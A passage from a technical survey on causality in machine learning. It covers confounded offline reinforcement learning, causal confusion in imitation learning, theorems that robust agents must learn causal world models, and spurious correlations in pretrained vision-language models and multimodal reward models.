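All the methods in this comparison trained only a small network on top of a frozen pretrained network. Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain, an advantage that ERM cannot have because it has no penalty. On PACS, tests rejected all three conditions for every choice of test domain, so SaCRL was selecting the closest approximation. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs, SaCRL had 95.0% accuracy, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They attribute the tie to the network's pretraining on similar photographs. They report no such test for drawings or cartoons, where SaCRL's advantage had been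 larger.

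## Reinforcement learning with hidden confounding

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. It tries to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that brings a high total reward. It can learn online, by trying actions itself, or offline, from logs of actions that someone else chose. Offline learning is attractive in medicine, where trial and error is dangerous but hospitals have years of records.

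An agent that acts is intervening, because it replaces the mechanism that would otherwise produce the action with its own policy. That policy depends only on what the agent has observed, so given those observations, no hidden variable can influence both the action and the reward. In logged data, a hidden variable can influence both, because the person or program that chose the action may have known things the logs leave out. For example, a doctor's choice of treatment depends partly on how ill the patient looks, which also reflects the patient's chances.

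*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) builds a general framework on this difference. Standard offline methods assume no unmeasured confounders. This assumption holds automatically for data from an agent's own actions, but for logs it depends on how someone else made decisions, and researchers generally can't verify it from the logs.

### Two treatments and a hidden condition

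Suppose that a disease has a severe form, U = 0, and a mild form, U = 1, and that both are equally common. Doctors recognise the form but don't record it. They give every severe case treatment 0 and every mild case treatment 1. Researchers call such options arms, after the levers of slot machines, and call one-step problems of this kind bandits. The success rates are:

| | Severe form | Mild form | If everyone got this arm | In the logs |
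|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Arm 0 is better for both forms of the disease, but arm 1 has the higher success rate in the logs because only mild cases got it. More records would make the estimates more precise without removing this bias. A learner that chooses the arm with the higher logged success rate would give everyone arm 1. This would lower the overall success rate from the doctors' 0.6 to 0.5, whereas giving everyone arm 0 would raise it to 0.7.

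Weighting the records by the probability of each action doesn't help either. Without U, the doctor seems to have chosen each arm with 50% probability for every patient, so all the weights are equal and the estimates stay at 0.5 and 0.7.

Problems with many steps have the same difficulty. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two inventory problems in which a manager makes a daily decision. The logs have the same distribution in both, with an average profit of 0.1 a day whatever the manager decides. In one problem, the decision has no effect on profit. In the other, a simple rule based on the current stock would earn 0.82 a day, but the manager's decisions respond to a hidden condition in a way that cancels the benefit. Both problems satisfy the Markov property, the usual assumption that the future depends on the past only through the current state, so checking this property cannot reveal the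 confounding.

### What the logs alone allow

The logs still bound each arm's average success rate. Half the patients got arm 0, and half of those recovered, which contributes 0.25 to the arm's average. The other half never got arm 0, so their success rate with it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, contributing 0 to 0.5. The average for arm 0 lies in [0.25, 0.75]. The same calculation for arm 1 starts from 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and gives [0.35, 0.85]. Both ranges contain the true values, 0.7 and 0.5.

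For any reward Y between 0 and 1 and any arm x, the general formula is

E[Y | x]·P(x) ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ E[Y | x]·P(x) + 1 − P(x).

Bareinboim and colleagues credit these limits to work by Manski in 1990 and Robins in 1989. No method can narrow them without further assumptions or another kind of data. The limits are 1 − P(x) apart, which is the share of cases in which the logging policy chose an action other than x, and collecting more logs doesn't reduce this gap.

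Logs alone are therefore never enough to prove that one arm is better than another. The upper limit for an arm x is at least 1 − P(x), and the lower limit for any other arm is at most its share of the logs, which can't exceed 1 − P(x). Logs alone also can't prove that giving everyone the same arm would work better than the doctors' choices, because an arm's lower limit counts only the doctors' successes with that arm.

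Assuming that the confounding is limited can narrow the ranges. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which the user sets a number Γ for the strength of the confounding, where 1 means no confounding and larger values give wider ranges. If someone assumed in the example that every patient had between a 40% and a 60% chance of getting either arm, the ranges would shrink to about [0.42, 0.58] for arm 0 and [0.625, 0.75] for arm 1. These ranges no longer overlap, but they favour the wrong arm because the assumption is false, as the doctors' choice depended entirely on U.

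### Adjusting for what the records contain

If the records include all the confounders Z, the true effect of an arm follows from the adjustment formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z)·P(z).

Averaging the success rates for each value of Z, weighted by that value's proportion in the whole population, gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 for arm 0.

However, the formula needs examples of each arm at each value of Z. The doctors never gave arm 0 to a mild case, so its success rate of 0.9 on mild cases isn't in the logs, and recording U would not narrow the ranges. If the doctors instead chose the other arm for a random 10% of patients, the raw success rates in the logs would be 0.54 for arm 0 and 0.66 for arm 1, but adjusting for U would give the correct 0.7 and 0.5.

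When decisions are made in sequence, the data available at each step must block every confounding path between that step's action and later rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues show that this condition can hold even if some confounders are hidden. For example, a hidden variable that influences both an action and a state causes no problem if that state does not affect the reward.

Sometimes the records contain an intermediate step between action and outcome, and this can be enough even if nobody recorded U. Return to the doctors who always follow the form of the disease. Suppose that both arms work only by raising the level of some substance in the blood, and that the form of the disease does not affect this level. The level becomes high in 75% of patients on arm 0 and 25% of those on arm 1. The logs contain these success rates:

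| | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given arm 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Patients given arm 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In both groups, a high level raises the success rate by 0.4. The groups are the same size, so in the whole population the success rate would be 0.8 with a high level and 0.4 with a low one. This correctly gives a success rate of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 for arm 0 and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 for arm 1. This method, front-door adjustment, fails if the arms also affect success other than through the level, or if the disease itself changes the level.

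### Proxies and instruments

A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about a hidden confounder. Suppose the doctors make the 10% random exceptions and the records include two laboratory tests, A and B. Each test correctly identifies the form of the disease 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to each other, to the treatment and to recovery.

| Method | Arm 0 | Arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
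| Raw logs | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Adjusting for test A as if it were U | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Combining tests A and B | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Adjusting for one imperfect test removes only part of the confounding, and arm 1 still looks better. Combining the tests works because, in any group of patients on the same arm, the success rate and the share for whom test B reads "mild" both depend on how many have the mild form. Among patients on arm 0 for whom test A reads "severe", test B reads "mild" for 22% and the success rate is 0.51. Among those for whom test A reads "mild", test B reads "mild" for 38% and the success rate is 0.62. The success rate therefore rises by about two thirds of a percentage point for each percentage point in test B's share. Extending this line to 50%, the share in the whole population, gives a success rate of 0.7 for arm 0.

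Researchers call the function that turns test B's readings into success rates a bridge function. It need not be a straight line when the confounders are more complicated, and the proxies must vary enough with the confounder to determine the function. The assumption that the errors are unrelated is also demanding. For instance, the calculation would need to change if doctors had looked at test B before deciding.

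An instrument influences the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the doctors always choose the arm by the form of the disease, except on randomly chosen days when arm 1 runs short and they give arm 0 to half of the mild cases. On those days, the share of patients on arm 0 rises from 50% to 75%, and the success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Dividing 0.05 by 0.25 gives a benefit of 0.2 for each patient who switches to arm 0. This is the benefit for the mild cases whose treatment the shortage changed. It applies to everyone here only because arm 0 helps both forms equally, which we can't confirm from the logs.

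### Pessimistic policies

If only a range is available for each policy's value, a cautious learner can choose the policy with the best worst case. This guarantees a minimum level of performance but may not find the best policy. In the original example, the learner would choose arm 1, whose lower limit is 0.35, over arm 0, whose lower limit is 0.25. Arm 1 succeeds 50% of the time, so the guarantee holds, but arm 0 would have succeeded 70% of the time.

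A stricter rule replaces the doctors' policy only if the lower limit on the new policy's success rate exceeds the doctors' rate of 0.6. With ranges from logs alone, this rule would never switch everyone to one arm. It becomes useful once proxies, instruments or a believable limit on confounding have narrowed the ranges.

Pessimism also helps when logs may contain only a few examples of some actions. A rare action can have a high average reward by luck, and a learner that goes by the highest estimate will tend to pick it. Choosing by a lower confidence limit avoids this.

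### Moving a policy to another population

The best policy for one population may not be the best for another. Suppose that arm 0 succeeds for 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones, while arm 1 succeeds for 60% of both. If a hospital must assign every patient to the same arm, arm 0 is better when 75% of its patients are young, with a success rate of 70% compared to 60% for arm 1. When only 25% are young, arm 0's success rate falls to 50%, so arm 1 is better.

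Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, address hidden confounding together with differences between the source and target populations. They start from logs of several source populations. One log may contain a good instrument, for example, and another useful proxies. They then use selection diagrams, which mark the mechanisms that may differ between populations, to determine what carries over to the target population.

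Their method first expresses the expected rewards in the target population through equations for bridge functions. It then estimates these functions and keeps all those that fit the data about equally well. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over the functions it kept. This pessimism covers the errors from limited data that remain after the instruments and proxies have dealt with the confounding.

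For one-step decisions and a simple class of linear functions, Liao and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. The guarantee also depends on how different the populations are and how well the logs cover the relevant actions. A second version of the method handles sequences of decisions but requires stronger assumptions, including Gaussian noise in the transitions between states. Neither guarantee holds if the diagram is wrong or the instrument is invalid.

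### Logs as a head start for online learning

An agent that will later choose its own actions can use the logs to reduce the number of trials it needs. A standard online method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as that arm is played more, and plays the arm with the highest score. UCB therefore keeps trying rarely played arms until there is fairly strong evidence that they are worse.

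Adding logged data to an agent's own trials can make the agent perform worse. In a simulation by Bareinboim and colleagues, arm 0 never succeeded in the logs and arm 1 succeeded 37.5% of the time, although their true success rates were 40% and 30%. When UCB started with 5,000 logged examples, it overrated arm 1, the worse arm, for nearly all of the next 10,000 rounds and did much worse than UCB without logs.

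Their alternative, UCB⁺, uses the logs only to calculate a range for each arm and keeps the arm's score within it. This speeds up learning if a worse arm's upper limit lies below the best arm's true average. In a second simulation, arm 1 made up 80% of the logs and succeeded 12.5% of the time, so its upper limit was 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.3. Arm 0's true average was 0.4, and UCB⁺ settled on that arm almost immediately. In this case, the proven limit on the total reward lost over 10,000 rounds falls from about 247 to about 1.3.

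In the first simulation, the upper limit for arm 1 was 0.5, and UCB⁺ did no better than UCB without logs. The disease example is similar, since arm 1's upper limit of 0.85 is above arm 0's true average of 0.7. UCB⁺ therefore helps most when the logs contain many failures of a bad arm. If the ranges are accurate, UCB⁺'s guarantee is never worse than ordinary UCB's.

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends this use of upper limits to simulated robots. Reward shaping gives an agent extra reward for reaching promising states. A standard version adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ(s) is a score for state s and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. This doesn't change which policy is best, but a good score can help the agent find that policy much faster.

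The ideal score is the highest total reward obtainable from a state. Confounded logs do not determine this value, so Juliani and colleagues use an upper limit V(s) on it:

V(s) = max_x [ P(x | s)·(R(s, x) + γ·E[V(s′)]) + (1 − P(x | s))·(b + γ·max V) ]

Here R(s, x) is the average logged reward, b is the largest possible reward, and max V is the highest limit for any state. The formula uses the logged data when the logging policy chose action x, and the best possible outcome otherwise. With a single step and b = 1, this is the calculation from the disease example, which gives 0.85.

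Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so the probability of any exact action is zero and the formula doesn't work directly. Juliani and colleagues replace the best action with an average over the logged actions, and the best state overall with the best nearby state. With these changes, the score may no longer be an upper limit. A poor score can slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

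In one test, a simulated one-legged robot had to learn to hop without sensing the angle of its thigh, while the logs came from a robot that could sense it. Without shaping, the robot performed less than half as well as one with full sensing. Juliani and colleagues report that, across a set of such tasks, their method consistently outperformed both no shaping and two shaping methods that ignore confounding.

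### Experiments, and what they leave open

The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues includes its own experiments on tasks they built. In four of these tasks, a hidden variable U is fixed at the start of each episode and determines the best behaviour, and the agent receives unreliable hints about U. On average, a standard agent succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% for an agent that was told the value of U and 98.7% for the causal method.

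This evidence is weaker than it looks. The causal method estimates U with a network trained on the true values of U, which would be unavailable if U were hidden. The standard agent also had no memory, so it could not combine information from different steps. The agents chose their own actions, so the problem of confounding in logged data did not arise.

Three other tasks do use confounded logs. In one, the best dose of a drug depends on a patient's hidden sensitivity, and the logs come from a doctor who misjudges it. A policy that received a proxy for sensitivity averaged a reward of 0.712 over the three tasks, compared with 0.432 for a policy without it. But the proxy would help even without confounding, because the best dose depends on sensitivity. Both policies learned to copy the logged doses, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of extra information from the benefit of a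 causal correction. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks standard benchmarks.

All the tests described here are simulations, in which researchers know the true effect of every action. The survey mentions gains of 40–70% in the success rates of real robots, but those policies have to cope with a change in visual appearance, not with confounded logs. Its intensive care figure, "policy improves survival by 2–8%", seems to be an example of how to report a range, not an actual result.

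Hidden confounding is a practical concern in medical records. Liao and colleagues warn that patients often stop receiving some treatments when they switch to comfort care at the end of life. If the records omit this switch, a learned policy may also withdraw those treatments from patients who could recover.

A small trial is the most direct check on a method's answer. With 100 randomly assigned patients on each arm of the disease example, the standard error of the difference in success rates would be about 0.07, so the true difference of 0.2 would usually be clear. Before assigning an arm at random, the trial could also record which one the doctor would have chosen, an idea Bareinboim and colleagues develop as counterfactual randomisation. In this example, the doctor's intended choice reveals U. Arm 0 would have the higher success rate in both groups: 0.5 against 0.3 among patients the doctor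 meant to give arm 0, and 0.9 against 0.7 among the others.

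## Causal models inside agents

Logged data can mislead an agent about the effects of actions and about the causes of the actions it is trying to copy. In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert, such as a human driver, instead of learning from rewards. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the expert's observations.

### Copying the brake light

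*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

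Testing on more recordings doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver brakes in long stretches, so the action changes from one moment to the next only 2% of the time. On the recordings, a policy that copies the light is then right 98% of the time, while one that looks for pedestrians but misreads the road 5% of the time is right only 95%. But when the first policy drives the car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

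De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and three Atari games. Policies trained without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse than the policy without it.

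They found the same pattern in an earlier driving study set in a realistic video game, where some policies also saw the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, since it would have made predictions on held-out recordings worse.

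### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage fix. They first train a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, and give it an extra input that marks which ones are hidden. The trained network then contains a policy for every possible set of causes of the expert's action.

The second stage chooses between these policies. The learner either asks the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, or runs the policies and compares their total rewards. Even 30 inputs have about a billion subsets, so instead of trying every subset, the learner fits a linear regression with one weight per input.

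On the hill and hopping tasks, running policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. A competing method that matches the expert's whole behaviour needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well at hopping. Asking the expert also worked on these tasks but not on the Atari games, where running policies removed the harm from the extra input in two games and reduced it in the third.

The method depends on inputs that separate causes from side effects. When de Haan and colleagues rotated the hill task's inputs to mix them, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The method also needs rewards or an expert who can answer questions, and many imitation problems offer neither. De Haan and colleagues tested it only on tasks where they had added the misleading input themselves.

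*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids the search by assuming that the misleading input is the previous action, so its method can learn from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead vary the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, though it may leave some misleading inputs visible. They demonstrate the method on two simple control tasks.

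The problem persists in current robots. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding past observations often makes them worse. It instead gives the policy a few important past frames rather than the whole history. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robot policies' reliance on irrelevant visual details as an unresolved problem, even for large pretrained models.

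Changing the demonstrations can also help. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion usually occurred with a particular background colour. A method called Cupid traced the robot's failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background, while another method wrongly attributed them to the stacked book. After the data was rebalanced, the robot succeeded 84% of the time against the white background.

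### When the expert knows more than the learner

Hiding inputs can't help if the learner lacks information that the expert used. Suppose one treatment works only for the severe form of a disease and another only for the mild form, and both forms are equally common. A doctor who recognises the form can cure everyone. A learner that can't tell the forms apart will cure half the patients, however it chooses between the treatments.

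*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) uses the causal graph to determine when a learner can match the expert's results. Behavioural cloning is valid in the simplest case, where the learner observes all the direct causes of the expert's action. More generally, it is enough to observe variables that block every back-door path (one that starts with an arrow into the action) between the action and the outcome. The learner then copies how often the expert chose each action for each value of those variables.

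For example, suppose that the form of the disease affects recovery only through blood pressure, which the learner can see. If doctors gave the first treatment to 80% of patients with high blood pressure, the learner can give it to a random 80% of such patients. Many patients will get a different treatment from the one their doctor would have chosen, but the overall recovery rate will be the same, because at a given blood pressure the form of the disease makes no further difference to recovery.

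*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes that this kind of graphical condition is necessary and sufficient in general, but that imitation sometimes works without it. The two-treatment example from the previous section is such a case. Arm 0 is better by the same amount for both forms of the disease, so a learner that assigns the arms by coin toss matches the doctors' 60% success rate. Imitation is still a limited goal, since giving everyone arm 0 would succeed 70% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues show how a learner with partial knowledge of the reward can do better than the expert.

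Extra inputs can also harm imitation learning. In a simulated maze from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), an ant-like robot can't observe its orientation but has a compass that the wind disturbs. Learners that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes direction. Causal methods ignore the compass and learn to navigate from the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

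### Invariant state representations

If nobody knows which inputs are misleading, a learner with data from several environments can search for a representation φ of its observations x that satisfies an invariance condition. One version requires

P(reward, φ(next x) | φ(x), action)

to be the same in every environment. This extends invariant prediction from a single target to the whole course of an episode.

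With named variables, one can work backwards from the reward to find which variables the representation must include. A robot that balances a pole is rewarded for keeping it upright, so the representation must include the pole's angle. The next angle depends on how fast the pole is turning, so the representation must include the speed too, even if speed has no direct effect on the current reward. The colour of the wall affects neither the angle nor the speed, so the representation can leave it out.

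The experimental evidence is limited. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues added a spurious feature to a pole-balancing task with three versions of the physics. They report that their causal method removed 99.8% to 100% of the resulting performance gap. However, the method is built to ignore spurious features, so the experiment measures the benefit of removing such a feature but doesn't test whether the method can find one.

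*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) studies a more realistic setting, in which policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies can wrongly associate a task with the camera view in the demonstrations. The paper's method, DILL, trains the policy to predict a representation of the future that doesn't depend on details like the camera view. On a benchmark with changes to the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, DILL had the highest average success rate among methods with the same inputs, and its performance dropped substantially less than theirs. These are all changes in appearance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether DILL can handle a change in dynamics, such as a heavier object.

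### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

An agent that knows the true causal model can work out a good decision after any known intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a converse: an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. The theorem makes these assumptions:

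- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't influence the other variables that determine its utility. Diagnosis fits this assumption, but steering a robot doesn't.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables.
- The variables take finitely many values and include all common causes. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent has low regret after every local intervention on any of these variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. Regret is the utility lost compared with the best policy for the changed environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it or adding a constant.

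If the regret is zero, then in almost all environments the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average. If the regret is at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

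The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition behind the result. To keep its utility high despite disturbances, an agent must account for how the direct causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on up the graph. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a similar result without assuming that the agent's actions leave its environment unchanged.

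### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof extracts the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Let X be exposure to a pollutant and Y a disease, each either present or absent. The agent sees neither and decides whether to treat a patient. Its utility is 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated, and 0 otherwise, so it should treat when the chance of disease is above 50%. To find the chance of disease if everyone were exposed, which in this example is 80%, we can proceed as follows:

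1. Tell the agent that an intervention has exposed everyone. It treats.
2. Tell it that an intervention has exposed everyone and also made everyone healthy. It doesn't treat.
3. Mix the two, so that the first intervention happens with probability q and the second otherwise. The chance of disease is now 0.8q. As q rises from 0 to 1, the agent starts treating at q = 0.625.
4. Divide 0.5 by 0.625, which gives 0.8.

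Repeating the procedure for a population with no exposure might give a disease rate of 20%, which would show that exposure causes the disease. If the rate in the original population is 38%, then 30% of people are exposed, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The whole causal model can therefore be worked out from the agent's treatment decisions.

The estimate is less precise if the agent has some regret. An agent that may lose up to 0.1 in utility could start treating anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the estimate would lie between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how the errors depend on the regret.

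The theorem limits what a learner can transfer to new environments. If its data come from one environment and fit both X → Y and Y → X, no algorithm can use them to guarantee low regret under every shift of X and Y. Otherwise, one could infer the causal direction from the algorithm's policies, even though the data don't determine it. Further assumptions or unlabelled data from the new environments could supply the missing information.

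### What counts as robust

The theorem judges robustness by regret, whereas invariant predictors aim for stable error. In the two-feature example, an agent that knows the laboratory instrument's offset s can correct for it and predict 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·(X₂ − s), with an expected squared error of 0.5 at every hospital. The causal predictor's error is always 1, so its regret is always 0.5. Many of the predictors in earlier sections therefore don't meet the theorem's standard, and one can build them without a full causal model.

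The required set of shifts is also very large, since it includes interventions on variables that the agent can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't determine how much.

The theorem concerns what someone could infer from the agent's choices across all the shifts, not how the agent works internally. A table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy it as well as a network that reasoned with a graph. The agent also doesn't need the causal knowledge in advance. If it retrains on new data after each shift, some of that knowledge may come from those data.

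### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that face new goals in one fixed environment. They consider an agent that observes the full state of a finite environment, in which every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines P, the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

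√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 subgoals must encode the probability to within 0.07.

The proof again uses choices between two options. Suppose that a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time, and the robot must choose between two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose the second goal when k is well below 70 and the first when k is well above it, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability.

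This argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can choose the best action every time by knowing only which action is most likely to work, so its choices need not reveal anything about the exact probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

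An agent needs less causal knowledge to adapt to new goals than to new environments. If X and Y are two parts of the same state, the transition probabilities generally fit both X → Y and Y → X. The agent can plan perfectly for a new goal with these probabilities, but it needs to know the direction of the arrow to predict what happens when someone changes the mechanism of X.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of test goals. It proves that an agent with partial information needs memory to distinguish situations with different futures, provided the tests depend on that distinction. It also proves that the recovered model isn't generally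 enough to answer counterfactual questions. For example, knowing that each of two drugs cures half of all patients doesn't reveal whether a patient cured by one would also have recovered on the other.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring competence at every goal. They prove that any imperfect agent that considers only its goal and the current state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They instead check one transition at a time. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, an agent that passes must encode a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.02. However, their main algorithm needs the true probability to issue a certificate, so it is most useful in environments that people already understand.

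### Does building in a causal graph help?

Richens and colleagues argue that these results remove a key motivation for training agents without an explicit world model, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. But the theorem doesn't show which approach is better. If ordinary training can produce an implicit model, engineers may have less reason to build one in. An explicit model could still make an agent easier to inspect or let it learn from less data, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

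*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tests whether world models predict better out of distribution when they are given a causal graph, and whether the advantage is larger when the graph is more accurate. Five of its six world models received a graph that an algorithm had estimated from data, and the sixth received none. The experiment covered 1,240 training runs on 295 data sets from three environments.

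In the pooled results, worse graphs went with better predictions, but only because the environments differed greatly in size and difficulty. Within comparable groups of runs, worse graphs went with worse predictions, with correlations of up to 0.59. This does not show that the graphs helped, because the errors of a model that never received a graph had a correlation of 0.69 with the errors in the same graphs. The difference between the two kinds of model was not significant (p = 0.29). A likely explanation is that when a data set makes it hard to learn a graph, it also makes it hard to learn to predict. In seven further tests with changed layouts, the main graph-based model and the model without a graph again did about equally well.

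This null result doesn't contradict the theorems, because a network without an explicit graph may still encode causal information in its predictions. The graphs also contained errors, so a correct graph might have helped more. But engineers usually have to estimate the graph from data, and an estimated graph brought no detectable benefit in this experiment.

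## Causality and large pretrained models

Ordinary training became much more robust on Colored MNIST when the training environments were more varied. Large pretrained models learn from images and text from the web, which cover far more settings than the benchmarks for smaller models, so pretraining might weaken spurious correlations without any causal method. Networks might also learn how to do causal inference, either from simulated data or from text that explains it.

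### Spurious correlations that survive pretraining

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in models that answer questions about images. They started with the 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 1,717 of these errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers confirmed 194.

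For each confirmed case, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. If an umbrella had led the model to say that it was raining, for example, they generated sunny scenes with and without umbrellas. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, has 124 original images and 1,240 generated ones, all of which contain the misleading feature. These are the results for four of the 15 models they tested:

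| Model | Original images | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test, although the 30-point filter was loose. With ten images in each set, a model that is right half the time on both would show a gap that large by chance 13% of the time. The two sets also use different questions, and the ordinary ones may be easier.

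SpuriVerse therefore shows that broad pretraining left some spurious correlations in place, but not that they cause most errors. The 194 confirmed cases were less than 2% of GPT-4o's errors, though GPT-4o made the first selection itself and may have missed others. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25.0%.

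Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller data set, helped much more. The researchers fine-tuned two models on some of the spurious correlations and tested them on original images with others:

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
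| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong in SpuriVerse. This would also explain why they got worse at ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Each test set had only about 25 original images, but the gains from the generated images are too large to be due to chance.

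### Reward models that ignore the image

Fine-tuning can also introduce new shortcuts. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. A multimodal reward model should use the picture to score an answer about it, but *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often rely on the text alone.

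Three reward models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, each on a different collection of human or AI preferences. They picked the preferred of two answers 91.4% of the time on data from the collection each was trained on, but only 68.1% on data from the other two, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the images from both training and testing reduced accuracy on data from the same collection by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

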